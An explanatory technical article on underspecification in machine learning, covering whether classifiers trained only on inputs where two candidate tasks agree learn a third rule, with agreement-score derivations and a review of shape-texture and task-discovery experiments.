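# Whether models trained on an ambiguous task settle on a third solution that fits neither candidate

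## Training data that two tasks fit equally well

In supervised learning, a program studies examples labelled with the right answers and then has to give answers for new inputs. More than one rule usually fits the examples. Photographs of ducks tend to show water as well, so a network that seems to recognise ducks may be recognising lakes, as Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* Both rules fit such photographs, and they give different answers only when a duck appears without a lake, as in a car park, or a lake appears without a duck.

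When the training data fit both the rule the developer intended and a known shortcut, a model can learn a third rule that fits every training example. Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022) reported in *Task Discovery* that some image classifiers did this, and did so again when retrained. Ruling out the shortcut therefore does not show that a model learned the intended task. A related concern is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one intended.

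### Eight objects

Suppose a learner has to answer yes or no to each of eight toys, one for each combination of colour (red or blue), shape (ball or cube) and size (large or small). A *task*, or labelling, is a rule that gives every input a label, and two tasks differ if they give even one input different labels. The developer has two *candidate tasks* in mind. The task "red" gives yes to every red toy and no to the rest, and the task "round" gives yes to every ball and no to the rest.

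| Object | "Red" | "Round" | "At least two of red, round, large" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large red ball | yes | yes | yes |
| Small red ball | yes | yes | yes |
| Large blue cube | no | no | no |
| Small blue cube | no | no | no |
| Large red cube | yes | no | yes |
| Small red cube | yes | no | no |
| Large blue ball | no | yes | yes |
| Small blue ball | no | yes | no |

The candidates give the same label to the red balls and the blue cubes. These four objects form the *agreement set*, and the learner trains only on them. The red cubes and the blue balls form the *disagreement set*, which the developer keeps for testing. If τ₁ and τ₂ are the two candidates, the agreement set contains every input x with τ₁(x) = τ₂(x), and the disagreement set contains every x with τ₁(x) ≠ τ₂(x). Atanov and colleagues divide real photographs in the same way.

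Under the rule in the right-hand column, the answer is yes when at least two of the three properties hold. This rule classifies all four training objects correctly. On the disagreement set, its answers depend only on size, even though size alone doesn't predict the training labels (each class contains one large and one small object). The rule is a *third function*, a learned rule that fits the training set but matches neither candidate on the disagreement set.

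Many third functions fit the training data. Four test objects with two possible answers each allow 2⁴ = 16 patterns of answers, all compatible with the training labels. One pattern belongs to "red", one to "round" and fourteen to third functions. With a hundred test objects there would be 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, and still only two would belong to the candidates. That count does not make a third function likely, because learners are not equally likely to settle on every pattern.

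Which of several equally good fits a learner settles on depends on its *inductive bias*, meaning whatever in the architecture, optimiser or initialisation makes it prefer one fitting solution to another. The idea is older than modern neural networks. In a 1995 survey, Gordon and desJardins start from Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as any basis for preferring one generalisation to another "other than strict consistency with the instances". In the toy example, all sixteen patterns are consistent with the instances, so the choice among them depends entirely on bias.

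Scimeca and colleagues measured how strong such a preference can be. They generated images of simple shapes in which colour, shape, scale and orientation always varied together, so that each property predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on images in which the properties varied separately. A plain feed-forward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all relied on colour, with close to 100% accuracy when the test labels followed it. The ranking of the four properties hardly changed across ten random initialisations. On that evidence, "red" would be a reasonable guess for the eight toys, though their labels don't favour it.

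A *run* is one training of a model from a given random seed, with everything else held fixed. The seed typically determines the network's starting weights and the order in which the examples arrive. Atanov and colleagues found that fixing both of these, together with the small irregularities of arithmetic on graphics processors, made two trainings identical. Letting any one of the three vary was enough to make the networks differ on new images. So it takes many runs to find out what a learner does with ambiguous data, and several things can happen:

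- Every run says yes to the red cubes and no to the blue balls. The learner has adopted "red".
- Every run does the reverse, and the learner has adopted "round".
- Some runs adopt "red" and others adopt "round", a split between runs.
- Each run produces its own haphazard pattern. This amounts to guessing, even though each run fits the training set perfectly. Networks that Atanov and colleagues trained on random labels behaved like this: they fitted all the training images and agreed with one another on new ones about as often as two coins do.
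- Every run produces the same pattern, and it belongs to neither candidate. All of them might say yes to the large red cube and the large blue ball and no to the small ones.

An even split, pure guessing and the "at least two" rule all average 50% accuracy against "red" and 50% against "round". Because average accuracy cannot distinguish them, researchers also compute an agreement score, the probability that two independent runs give the same answer to a test input.

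### What "matches neither" means

"Matches neither" describes a model's whole pattern of answers. It can't describe a single answer about an object in the disagreement set, because the only labels are yes and no, and the candidates give opposite ones. For example, whichever label a model gives the large red cube will match one candidate's label.

Accuracy against "red" and accuracy against "round" therefore always add up to 100% on the disagreement set. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) relies on this in an experiment with strings of brackets. It scores models against only one of two rules, taking 100% to mean that a model follows that rule and 0% to mean that it follows the other.

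*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest test that decides between two candidate models. For the toys, one red cube would be enough if one of the two candidates were known to be correct. But a model that follows the "at least two" rule would appear to have learned "red" if tested on the large red cube, and "round" if tested on the small one. Because there are only two labels, the model's answer in a one-object test always matches one of the candidates, even if the model learned neither.

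Patterns that match neither candidate also differ in how close they come. Of the fourteen third patterns, eight differ from one of the candidates on a single object, and the other six match each candidate exactly half the time. No real network is perfect on thousands of test photographs, so by the strict definition almost every network that learned "red" with a few errors has learned a third function. Such cases are not very interesting, but a third function is more significant when it differs greatly from both candidates, or when independent runs differ from both in the same way on the same inputs.

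With three or more labels, a model's answer can match neither candidate. Suppose training contains only red balls (label 1), green cubes (label 2) and blue cones (label 3), and the test object is a red cube. The correct label is 1 by colour and 2 by shape. A model that answers 3 matches neither, so its accuracies on the colour and shape tasks can sum to less than 100%.

Not all published scores are computed on the disagreement set alone. Scimeca and colleagues average over the entire grid of combinations, including those on which all the properties agree. With three colours and three shapes, a network that uses only colour is right about shape on three of the nine combinations, so it scores 33.3% on shape rather than the zero it would score on the disagreement set alone.

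Scimeca and colleagues also repeated the experiment on photographs of faces, with age, gender and ethnicity varying together. The networks tended to classify by ethnicity, but none of the three properties accounted for their perfect accuracy on faces where all three agreed. The researchers suspect that the networks also used a cue nobody had labelled. They may be right, but a network that combined the named properties, much as the "at least two" rule does, could produce similar scores, so the result does not establish a hidden cue.

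### Settled and reproducible solutions

People use "converged" to mean two different things about training. A single run is *settled* when its answers to new inputs no longer change as training continues, which can be checked with later snapshots of that run. A solution is *reproducible* when independent runs give the same answers to new inputs, which can be checked by training with more seeds.

Settling and reproducibility do not imply each other. Each run on the toys might reach a different pattern of answers and keep it however long training continued, which would be settled but not reproducible. Or every run might follow the "at least two" rule after 1,000 steps and the "red" rule after 10,000. A researcher who stopped all runs at step 1,000 would find that they all agreed on a third function, though it was only a stage on the way to "red". Perfect accuracy on the training set does not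 rule this out, because the training labels do not directly constrain the answers to red cubes and blue balls, and those answers can keep changing after the training error reaches zero.

Real learning curves show both problems. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) tracks generative models as they learn a rule that their training data obey, and repeats the training with different seeds. It has no competing candidate tasks, but its results on timing are relevant. In a setting with little data, GPT-type models began to learn the rule anywhere between about 2,000 and 20,000 steps, and one run stayed near 50% accuracy for a while before mastering it. If training had stopped on that plateau, the recorded outcome would have been a half-learned rule. Of three runs of a diffusion model (the kind common in image generation), two learned the rule after roughly 100,000 steps. The third never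 reached the 90% threshold and memorised more of its training examples instead.

### Underspecification

The general name for this problem in machine learning is *underspecification*, from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues' *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022). They call a pipeline, the full procedure for training and validating a predictor, underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong test performance. The 2020 preprint specifies that this means performance on held-out data from the training domain.

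Ordinary validation does not show which rule a model has learned. Developers usually validate on fresh data of the same kind as the training data, which for the toys means more red balls and blue cubes. "Red", "round", the "at least two" rule and the other thirteen patterns would all score 100%.

D'Amour and colleagues found that predictors that looked equivalent in validation behaved very differently in deployment. They found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, genomics, and the prediction of clinical risk from health records. In 2001, Leo Breiman had already described how many models can fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. The newer term, underspecification, draws attention to the whole procedure. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial forecasting, counts the optimiser and the validation protocol as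 parts of the pipeline along with the data, so changing the optimiser can change which of the well-fitting predictors training produces.

The usual symptom is that models trained identically except for the random seed get similar validation scores but behave differently elsewhere. A pipeline can have the problem without showing this symptom. If a strong inductive bias led every run on the toys to learn the "at least two" rule, retraining with new seeds would reveal no such differences, and the developer would be just as wrong about what the model had learned.

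Models that score almost equally on data like their training data can still differ widely on other data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a two-billion-parameter speech-recognition model to 460 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings, and repeated the training with six seeds. The six word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. A developer who chose the run with the best LibriSpeech validation score would have picked the one that did worst on Common Voice.

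Any harder test would produce some of that widening. To check this, Ginjala and colleagues divided the standard deviation between seeds by the average error on each test set. The ratio was 1.1% on the easy LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7% on difficult ones from the same source and 18.6% on Common Voice, so most of the increase comes from the change of domain. The pattern was weaker in a model with eight billion parameters, where the spans over three seeds were 0.06 and 2.66 points.

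All the runs started from identical weights, so differences in initialisation played no part, and runs trained from scratch might well differ more. With 960 hours of more varied speech, the seed had much less effect on the gaps in accuracy between demographic groups, which were the study's main focus. Training for three passes through the original 460 hours instead of one made the runs differ more on those gaps but left their LibriSpeech scores unchanged.

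This experiment has no named candidate tasks, and an error rate does not identify the rule behind it. The six runs' error rates span 8.57 points, so the runs did not reach a common solution. This is underspecification without a reproducible third function. Finding out what each run learned about speech would take a different kind of test.

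## How agreement and accuracy tell the outcomes apart

On the disagreement set, a researcher can combine the agreement score (AS) with accuracy against a candidate (ACC), which is the share of test inputs on which a model gives that candidate's label, averaged over runs. A researcher with only one trained network can roughly estimate ACC but can't measure AS.

### The two formulas

Write f(x; w) for the answer that a run with final weights w gives to input x. Atanov and colleagues define the two scores as

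ACC(τ) = E[ f(x; w) = τ(x) ]

AS = E[ f(x; w₁) = f(x; w₂) ]

The square brackets equal 1 when the equality inside them holds and 0 otherwise. E is the average over test inputs and runs for ACC, and over test inputs and independent pairs of runs for AS. The formula for AS doesn't use test labels. The candidates affect AS only through the training set, where they give the same labels, so a learner has one AS but a separate ACC for each candidate.

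Now let p(x) be the share of runs that give candidate 1's label to x. With two labels, all the other runs give candidate 2's label, because x is in the disagreement set. Accuracy against candidate 1 is then just the average of p:

ACC = E[p]

Two independent runs both give candidate 1's label with probability p², and both give candidate 2's label with probability (1 − p)². Adding these and averaging over inputs gives

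AS = E[p² + (1 − p)²]

The expression inside the brackets equals 1 − 2p + 2p², and the average of p² is ACC² plus the variance of p over inputs. Substituting gives

AS = ACC² + (1 − ACC)² + 2·Var(p)

Since a variance can't be negative, AS is at least ACC² + (1 − ACC)². AS equals this minimum when p is the same for every input. It is higher when the runs mostly give candidate 1's label on some inputs and candidate 2's on others, as they would with a reproducible third function. At ACC = 0.5, the minimum is 0.5 and the variance of p is AS/2 − 1/4, which ranges from 0 when AS is 0.5 to 0.25 when AS is 1. An AS of 1 means that all runs give candidate 1's label on the same half of the inputs and candidate 2's on the other half.

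High agreement is less informative when ACC is close to 0 or 1. At ACC = 0.95, the floor is 0.905, so almost any set of runs with that accuracy will agree most of the time.

AS should be estimated only from pairs of different runs. If k of n runs give candidate 1's label to an input, the share of those pairs that agree is [k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]. Substituting k/n for p in p² + (1 − p)² biases the estimate upward, because it also pairs each run with itself, and a run always agrees with itself. For two runs that guess at random, this gives 0.75 on average, although the true AS is 0.5.

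### Scores for each outcome

The table assumes two labels and a test set taken entirely from the disagreement set.

| Outcome | ACC against candidate 1 | AS | Accuracy of each separate run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run adopts candidate 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every run adopts candidate 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Half of the runs adopt each candidate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 or 0 |
| Every run guesses | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.5 |
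| Every run learns the same third function, halfway between the candidates | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

An even split between the candidates has the same ACC and AS as guessing, because p is 0.5 everywhere in both cases. But every run in an even split has an accuracy of 1 or 0, whereas guessing runs cluster around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points on a thousand test inputs. A published average of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracies of the individual runs.

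The number of runs also matters. Atanov and colleagues trained two networks for each measurement of AS. If a learner's runs split evenly between the candidates, two runs will follow the same candidate half the time, and the result will look exactly like commitment. The other half of the time, they will disagree on everything. No single pair will give an AS near the true value of 0.5, which appears only as an average over many pairs.

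Even the separate accuracies can fail to distinguish a third solution from guessing. Suppose half of the runs on the eight toys say yes to the large test objects and no to the small ones, and the other half do the opposite. Every run scores 0.5 against "red", and AS is 0.5, as if the runs were guessing, but each half has learned a consistent third function. The agreement of individual pairs shows the difference, since it is 1 or 0 for these runs and about 0.5 for guessing ones.

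### What high agreement guarantees

High agreement implies that some labelling of the test inputs exists on which the runs are accurate. Atanov and colleagues prove this as their Proposition 1. Let the *majority labelling* give each test input the label that most runs give it. Then, for any labelling h of the test inputs,

ACC(majority labelling) ≥ AS ≥ 2·ACC(h) − 1

The left-hand inequality holds at each input separately. Let m be the larger of p and 1 − p, which is the share of runs that give the majority label. Then

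p² + (1 − p)² = p·p + (1 − p)·(1 − p) ≤ m·p + m·(1 − p) = m

Averaging over inputs turns the left side into AS and the right side into the accuracy of the majority labelling.

The right-hand inequality holds because two runs that both match a labelling h on an input also match each other there. Each run differs from h on an average share 1 − ACC(h) of the inputs, so the share on which at least one of them differs from h is at most 2·(1 − ACC(h)) on average. The two runs agree on all the other inputs, so their average agreement is at least 2·ACC(h) − 1.

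Suppose AS = 0.8. The majority labelling then has an accuracy of at least 80%. The variance formula holds for any labelling put in the place of candidate 1, so solving ACC² + (1 − ACC)² = 0.8 gives a maximum accuracy of about 88.7%. On average, the runs therefore match the majority labelling on between 80% and 89% of the test inputs.

Suppose also that accuracy against each candidate is 50%. Accuracy against the majority labelling is at least 80%, so the majority labelling can't be either candidate. It must differ from each of them on at least 30% of the test inputs, because accuracy against two labellings can differ only on inputs that they label differently. More generally, whenever AS is greater than both ACC and 1 − ACC, the majority labelling is a third function.

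None of this predicts accuracy on the labels a developer cares about. Atanov and colleagues note that test accuracy will be high if the test labels follow the majority labelling and low if they reverse it. The proposition also builds the majority labelling from the runs' own answers, and the proof doesn't require that labelling to follow a rule anyone could describe or to reflect anything the runs learned from the training labels.

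### Agreement for uninteresting reasons

A network that gives every test input the same label can be mistaken for one that has learned a third solution. If candidate 1 labels half of the disagreement set "yes", runs that label every input "yes" score ACC = 0.5 and AS = 1, the same as the third function in the table.

In the eight-toy example, a learner that says yes to all four test objects might have learned the rule "red or round", or it might equally say yes to anything unfamiliar. Both count as third functions under the strict definition, and answers on the disagreement set don't distinguish them, but a default answer is a much less interesting finding. Counting how often the runs give each label is a simple first check.

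Chance correction builds this check into the score. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists use for agreement between human raters, compares observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent raters:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If two runs each output yes on a random 95% of inputs, their observed and expected agreement are both 90.5% (0.95² + 0.05²), so κ = 0. If both runs always output yes, observed and expected agreement are both 1, so κ is 0/0, which is undefined and can't be read as strong evidence of a shared rule.

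The choice of what to put into the formula turns out to be important. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced *error consistency*, which applies kappa to whether each answer is right or wrong. Its expected agreement is acc₁·acc₂ + (1 − acc₁)(1 − acc₂), where acc₁ and acc₂ are the two accuracies. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, point out that researchers typically apply Cohen's kappa to the labels themselves. On a test set where each candidate says yes half the time, the two versions give very different results:

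| Behaviour of two runs | Raw agreement | Kappa on labels | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess yes or no evenly | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Say yes to a random 95% of inputs | 0.905 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Always say yes | 1 | undefined | 1 |
| Follow the same third function, with half its answers yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Error consistency does not detect the constant answer. With two labels, two runs are both right or both wrong exactly when they give the same answer, so observed agreement equals AS. Expected agreement is ACC² + (1 − ACC)² when the runs are equally accurate, which is the floor derived above. Error consistency therefore equals Var(p) / [ACC·(1 − ACC)]. It corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, but not for agreement caused by a bias toward one label, so kappa on labels is safer when testing for a third function.

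Klein and colleagues interpret kappa as the share of answers one classifier copies from another, assuming it draws the rest independently from the same distribution of labels. For example, an AS of 0.8 with evenly balanced answers gives κ = 0.6, as if the second run had copied 60% of its answers from the first and matched half of the rest by chance.

They also show that error consistency is a noisy statistic. In their simulations with a true value of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval still spanned about 0.2 at 400 test inputs. They compute these intervals by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the score many times on inputs redrawn at random from the test set. Redrawing inputs doesn't capture variation between seeds, so a retraining experiment should redraw the runs as well. Error consistency is undefined when both classifiers are perfectly accurate and always 0 when exactly one of them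 is, which makes it nearly useless for runs that have fully adopted a candidate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extend these measures for language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They object that error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores the models' confidence. Two models that give yes probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 would count as opposites. The paper's alternative, CAPA, multiplies the probabilities that the two models assign to each option, adds up the products, and corrects the total for chance. Goel and colleagues prove that CAPA reduces to error consistency when there are two labels and each model gives a single definite answer. In that setting, it therefore has the same weakness with constant answers.

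Two models can share shallow habits other than constant labels. If both favour early sentences, for example, their selections will overlap whatever the sentences mean. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares the sentences that language models and human readers mark in a document. Two of the models overlapped on 62.3% of their selections, but 42.0 of those percentage points came from position in the text. The study subtracts the overlap expected from position alone, but a chance correction like this removes only the habits that its baseline represents accurately. An earlier, faulty version of the baseline made pairs of simple algorithms appear to agree more than the human yardstick.

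Control runs can detect tendencies that nobody thought to model. One control is to train the same architecture on the same images with random labels, then measure AS on the same disagreement set. If the test images lead any trained network to favour one answer, these runs will also agree. Atanov and colleagues found chance-level agreement between networks trained on 45,000 randomly labelled images. They found more agreement with small training sets, and suggest that networks given few examples stay close to their initial weights, so their similarity has little to do with the data. The control runs therefore need the same number of training examples as the real ones.

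A second control measures agreement before any training, because untrained networks already agree more than chance would predict. Atanov and colleagues used 32 randomly initialised networks to label images and found an average similarity of 0.68, on a scale that starts at 0.5 because it ignores which class is called yes. An AS of 0.8 after training would be less impressive if the same networks had agreed at 0.7 beforehand.

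The random-label and untrained controls would not reveal a tendency to answer yes to unfamiliar objects if it appeared only after training on orderly labels, though the label counts would still give reason to suspect it.

### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that the rate at which two training runs disagree on unlabelled test data is close to their test error. If this held in every setting, two runs that always agreed would both be correct, so they could not both have learned the same third function.

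They trained networks on standard image collections, including CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one experiment, the networks saw 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and differed only in their initial weights. Average test error was 33.7% and average disagreement was 30.7%. When only the data order differed, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%. The networks disagreed almost as often as they erred, although one might have expected networks trained on identical data to make much the same mistakes and so disagree far less.

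They attribute the match between disagreement and error to calibration. The test inputs can be grouped by the share q of runs that answer yes. The runs, taken together, are calibrated if, for every q, yes is the correct answer for a share q of the inputs in that group. Two runs disagree on an input in the group with probability 2q(1 − q). A run errs with probability 1 − q on the share q of inputs where yes is correct, and with probability q on the remaining 1 − q, so its error rate in the group is also 2q(1 − q). Disagreement therefore equals error in every group, and so across all inputs.

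Agreement and accuracy can differ when the runs aren't calibrated. Kirsch and Gal (2022) observe in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that agreement is the accuracy the runs would have if the true labels had the same distribution as the runs' predictions. They give an example in which class A is correct 70% of the time but the model predicts it only 20% of the time. Accuracy is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, while agreement is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68.

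Kirsch and Gal mainly object that the method is circular. Checking calibration on a new dataset requires labels, and with labels one could measure the error directly. They tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse on inputs where the networks disagreed more, and on a related dataset that mixed in images from another source. Jiang and colleagues list the need for labels as a caveat. In their own tests on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the equality was roughly true for many combinations of training and test style, but not all.

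When the training set is ambiguous, the disagreement rate (1 − AS) isn't a reliable estimate of error, because it stays the same whichever candidate the developer had in mind. The errors against the two candidates add up to 100%, so disagreement can match both only if all three numbers are 50%, as happens when the runs guess or split evenly between the candidates. If every run learns the same function, the disagreement rate is 0, but the error against either candidate may be 50% if that function is a third solution, and the error is 100% if it is the wrong candidate. With two labels, the expected disagreement can't exceed 50%, so the method could never give an estimate of 100%.

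Calibration requires unanimous runs to be right every time, but on the disagreement set they can be unanimous and wrong. This doesn't contradict the results on CIFAR-10, where the test images resembled the training images and one set of labels applied to both. However, results from ordinary test sets are no reason to trust agreement on a disagreement set.

### Shape, texture and answers that match neither

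The formulas extend to tasks with more than two labels. Let p_k(x) be the share of runs that give label k to input x. Agreement becomes AS = E[Σ p_k²], summed over the labels, and guessing evenly among K labels gives an AS of 1/K. Proposition 1 still holds, by the same argument. The share of answers that match neither candidate is 1 minus the sum of the two accuracies. Runs could score 0 against both candidates and still agree perfectly.

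The best-known test of this kind examines whether image classifiers rely on shape or texture. Ordinary photographs of cats show both cat shapes and cat fur, so both cues usually fit the training labels. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues separated the cues in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) by using software to repaint one image in the style of another. Given an image of a cat with elephant skin, a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, assigned a probability of 63.9% to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% to black swan. The network clearly preferred texture to shape, but about 36% of its probability went to animals that supplied neither cue.

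The usual summary of such tests leaves those answers out. If n_s answers match the shape and n_t match the texture, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as that of a model with 80% shape accuracy and 20% texture accuracy. Yet 90% of the first model's answers match neither cue, while all of the second model's answers match one or the other.

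Real networks are closer to the bad case. Kim and colleagues tested a range of convolutional networks (the standard design for images before transformers) on the original conflict images. When the networks could use every label they had learned, they matched the shape on 4% of images and the texture on 21%, on average, so about 75% of their answers matched neither. When they could use only the benchmark's preselected classes, the figures rose to 20% and 30%, and about half of the answers still matched neither.

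Restricting the labels also changes the apparent preference. These averages give a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted set, for the same networks and images. The restriction replaces any first choice outside the list with a lower-ranked label from it, so a network whose first choice was "rabbit" can be credited with recognising the cat.

Much of the 75% share of unmatched answers probably reflects confusion over strange pictures, so the share alone doesn't show that these networks learned a third rule. Many of the images are hard to read. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name the texture in the conflict images, agreement was low, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.29, compared with 0.73 for shape. Even on cleaner images that the researchers made to show one cue at a time, the convolutional networks averaged only 46% accuracy for shape and 63% for texture.

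Some evidence suggests that networks use a cue that was not an option in the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the conflict images force a choice between two options and that the "texture" in them also carries colour and fragments of shape. They instead degraded one feature at a time in ordinary photographs. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the image into a coarse grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline. With a finer grid, which also breaks up the shapes of parts, it kept only 28%. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape.

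The comparison is slightly uneven because the manipulations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that a nearly identical smoothing filter preserved about 52% of the texture signal, while the fine shuffle preserved about 18% of the shape signal. That difference may explain some of the gap between 80% and 28%. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that shape and texture cover everything these networks could have learned.

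To establish a reproducible third function here, a researcher would need to show that separately trained networks give the same answer to the same image, and that this answer matches neither candidate. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found that networks of different designs were more consistent with one another on the conflict images than people were. But their measure, error consistency, records only whether each answer was correct, so two networks that wrongly answered "lemur" and "swan" for the same image would count as consistent.

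*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a more suitable measure. It counts how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of the cases where at least one of them is wrong. Its chance baseline is how often the remaining models give the same wrong answer as each other on each question. This baseline works for comparing different models, but not for comparing retrained copies of one model. If every copy had learned the same third function, the remaining copies would share wrong answers as often as the pair under study, and the correction would subtract the effect the researcher was looking for. For retrained copies, the baseline would have to come from control runs instead, such as networks trained on random labels.

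## The image-classification experiment that reported a third solution

Atanov and colleagues were the first to claim that retrained image classifiers can share a third solution. Their main aim was to find out which labellings of a set of photographs a neural network can generalise on, including labellings that no person would think of. The third solutions appeared when they made these labellings compete with one another, and they report the results in a scatter plot and a short appendix.

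### Searching for labellings instead of networks

Atanov and colleagues fixed the network and searched for tasks with a high agreement score (AS), reversing the usual practice of fixing a task and looking for a network that learns it well. They treat agreement as a minimum requirement for generalisation because, if two runs trained on the same labels give unrelated answers to new images, at most one of them can have learned the task.

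The researchers first checked the score on tasks of known quality. They made 20 tasks by labelling five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes "yes", out of 252 possible choices, and for comparison labelled the same images at random 20 times. For each task they trained two copies of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, on 45,000 images and compared the copies' answers on another 5,000. AS was about 0.85 for the human-made tasks and near chance for the random labels. A plain feed-forward network and a vision transformer showed the same separation, with somewhat lower scores.

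The random labellings are a fair sample of all possible labellings, so tasks with a high AS must be rare, and drawing labels at random would almost never produce one. The researchers searched for them by repeating four steps:

1. A "task network" assigns a label to every training image. Its weights define the current task.
2. Two new networks with different starting weights train on those labels.
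3. The researchers compare the two networks' answers on images that neither has trained on.
4. They adjust the task network's weights in the direction that increases the agreement.

The fourth step takes a lot of computation because it requires working out how a small change in the labels would have altered the entire training of both networks. To reduce this, Atanov and colleagues cut the training in the second step to 50 updates and replaced the count of matching answers with a smooth measure. The shortened procedure ranked tasks in nearly the same order as the full one, with a rank correlation of 0.92. When they measured AS again on the finished tasks with full training, it was still high.

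Repeated searches tended to find the same task. To find different ones, the researchers used a single network for all the tasks, which places each photograph at a point on a sphere, and defined each task as a flat cut through the centre, with "yes" on one side. A penalty spread the points evenly over the sphere, so two cuts at right angles give labellings that match on only about half of the images. The 32 tasks they took from one such sphere had an average similarity of 0.51, where 0.5 is the minimum, and their AS was similar to that of the human-made tasks.

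### What the discovered tasks look like

Some of the discovered tasks seem to depend on colour. In one, the clearest "yes" images contain blue sky or water and the clearest "no" images are orange. Others have no pattern that people can easily see. Atanov and colleagues' project page has a quiz on several of these, in which visitors study examples of both classes and then try to label new images. ResNet-18 runs agree on about 88% of new images for these tasks, but people will probably find it hard to do better than guessing.

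A task the researchers built by hand shows how this can happen. They picked one pixel position and labelled an image "yes" if the green value there was above a threshold. Networks trained on this task had an AS of about 0.98 and a test accuracy of 0.96. Replacing every other pixel with noise left accuracy almost unchanged, while randomising only the chosen pixel reduced it to 0.5. The networks had learned exactly this rule, but the labels would seem random to a person looking at the two groups of images.

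Few of the discovered tasks resembled the human-made ones. The search found tasks closer to the object classes when Atanov and colleagues supplied the task network with features from a system that had already learned to ignore changes of colour. In one of these tasks, the "yes" images show vehicles against various backgrounds. High agreement doesn't identify the tasks that people care about. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection with more closely related classes, the human-made tasks scored below 0.65, while all the discovered ones scored above 0.8.

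### Training where two tasks agree

Atanov and colleagues took a human-made task and a discovered task as the two candidates, trained a network on the agreement set and tested it on the disagreement set. They call this division of the dataset an *adversarial split*. They chose only which images went into each set and left the images and labels unchanged. For comparison, they trained networks on random splits of about the same size and class balance.

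| Images | Task | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, adversarial split |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | two groups of five classes | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | all ten classes | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (faces of celebrities) | blond hair or not | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 classes | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The first row is the easiest to interpret. Because there are only two labels, an accuracy of 0.17 against the human-made task means 0.83 against the discovered one. These networks reach about the same accuracy (0.81) when they learn a human-made task from a random split. They had therefore learned the discovered task instead of the human-made one, with about the usual number of errors, and a third solution isn't needed to explain the result.

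The rows for ten and for 1,000 classes involve only a partial correlation, because a yes-or-no task can't supply a rival label for each image. The researchers divided the classes into two groups. An image went into the training half if the discovered task gave "yes" and its class was in the first group, or if the task gave "no" and its class was in the second. The test half had the reverse pairing. In one of the CIFAR-10 splits on the project page, the first five classes look yellowish and the last five bluish. Colour can help a network choose between the groups, but it can't help it tell a cat from a deer, which are in the same group. Accuracy fell on the test half but stayed above chance, which is 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on ImageNet. These drops show that the networks relied on the extra cue, but not whether they found a third solution.

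The full search required too much computation for large collections, so for CelebA and ImageNet the researchers used an untrained network to define the second task. They ranked the images by its output and labelled the top half "yes". CelebA's first task, identifying blond hair, is also a yes-or-no task, so both tasks are true candidates. An accuracy of 0.42 against "blond" therefore means 0.58 against the untrained network's labels, which is far from matching either task. The networks can't have reached this result by always answering "not blond", because only about 15% of the photographs show blond hair and that answer would have scored over 80%. The project page swaps the adversarial figures for CelebA and ImageNet, which would make the two accuracies 0.29 and 0.71. Atanov and colleagues report no AS for this split, so the networks may have shared a third solution or may have made different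 errors.

### Fourteen tasks in pairs

Atanov and colleagues tested which of two tasks a network will learn by building an adversarial split for every pair of tasks from a set of ten discovered and four human-made ones. Of the 91 pairs, 45 contained two discovered tasks, 40 contained one of each kind, and 6 contained two human-made tasks. For each pair, they compared the accuracy on the disagreement set with the difference between the two tasks' agreement scores, which they had measured separately for each task on random splits.

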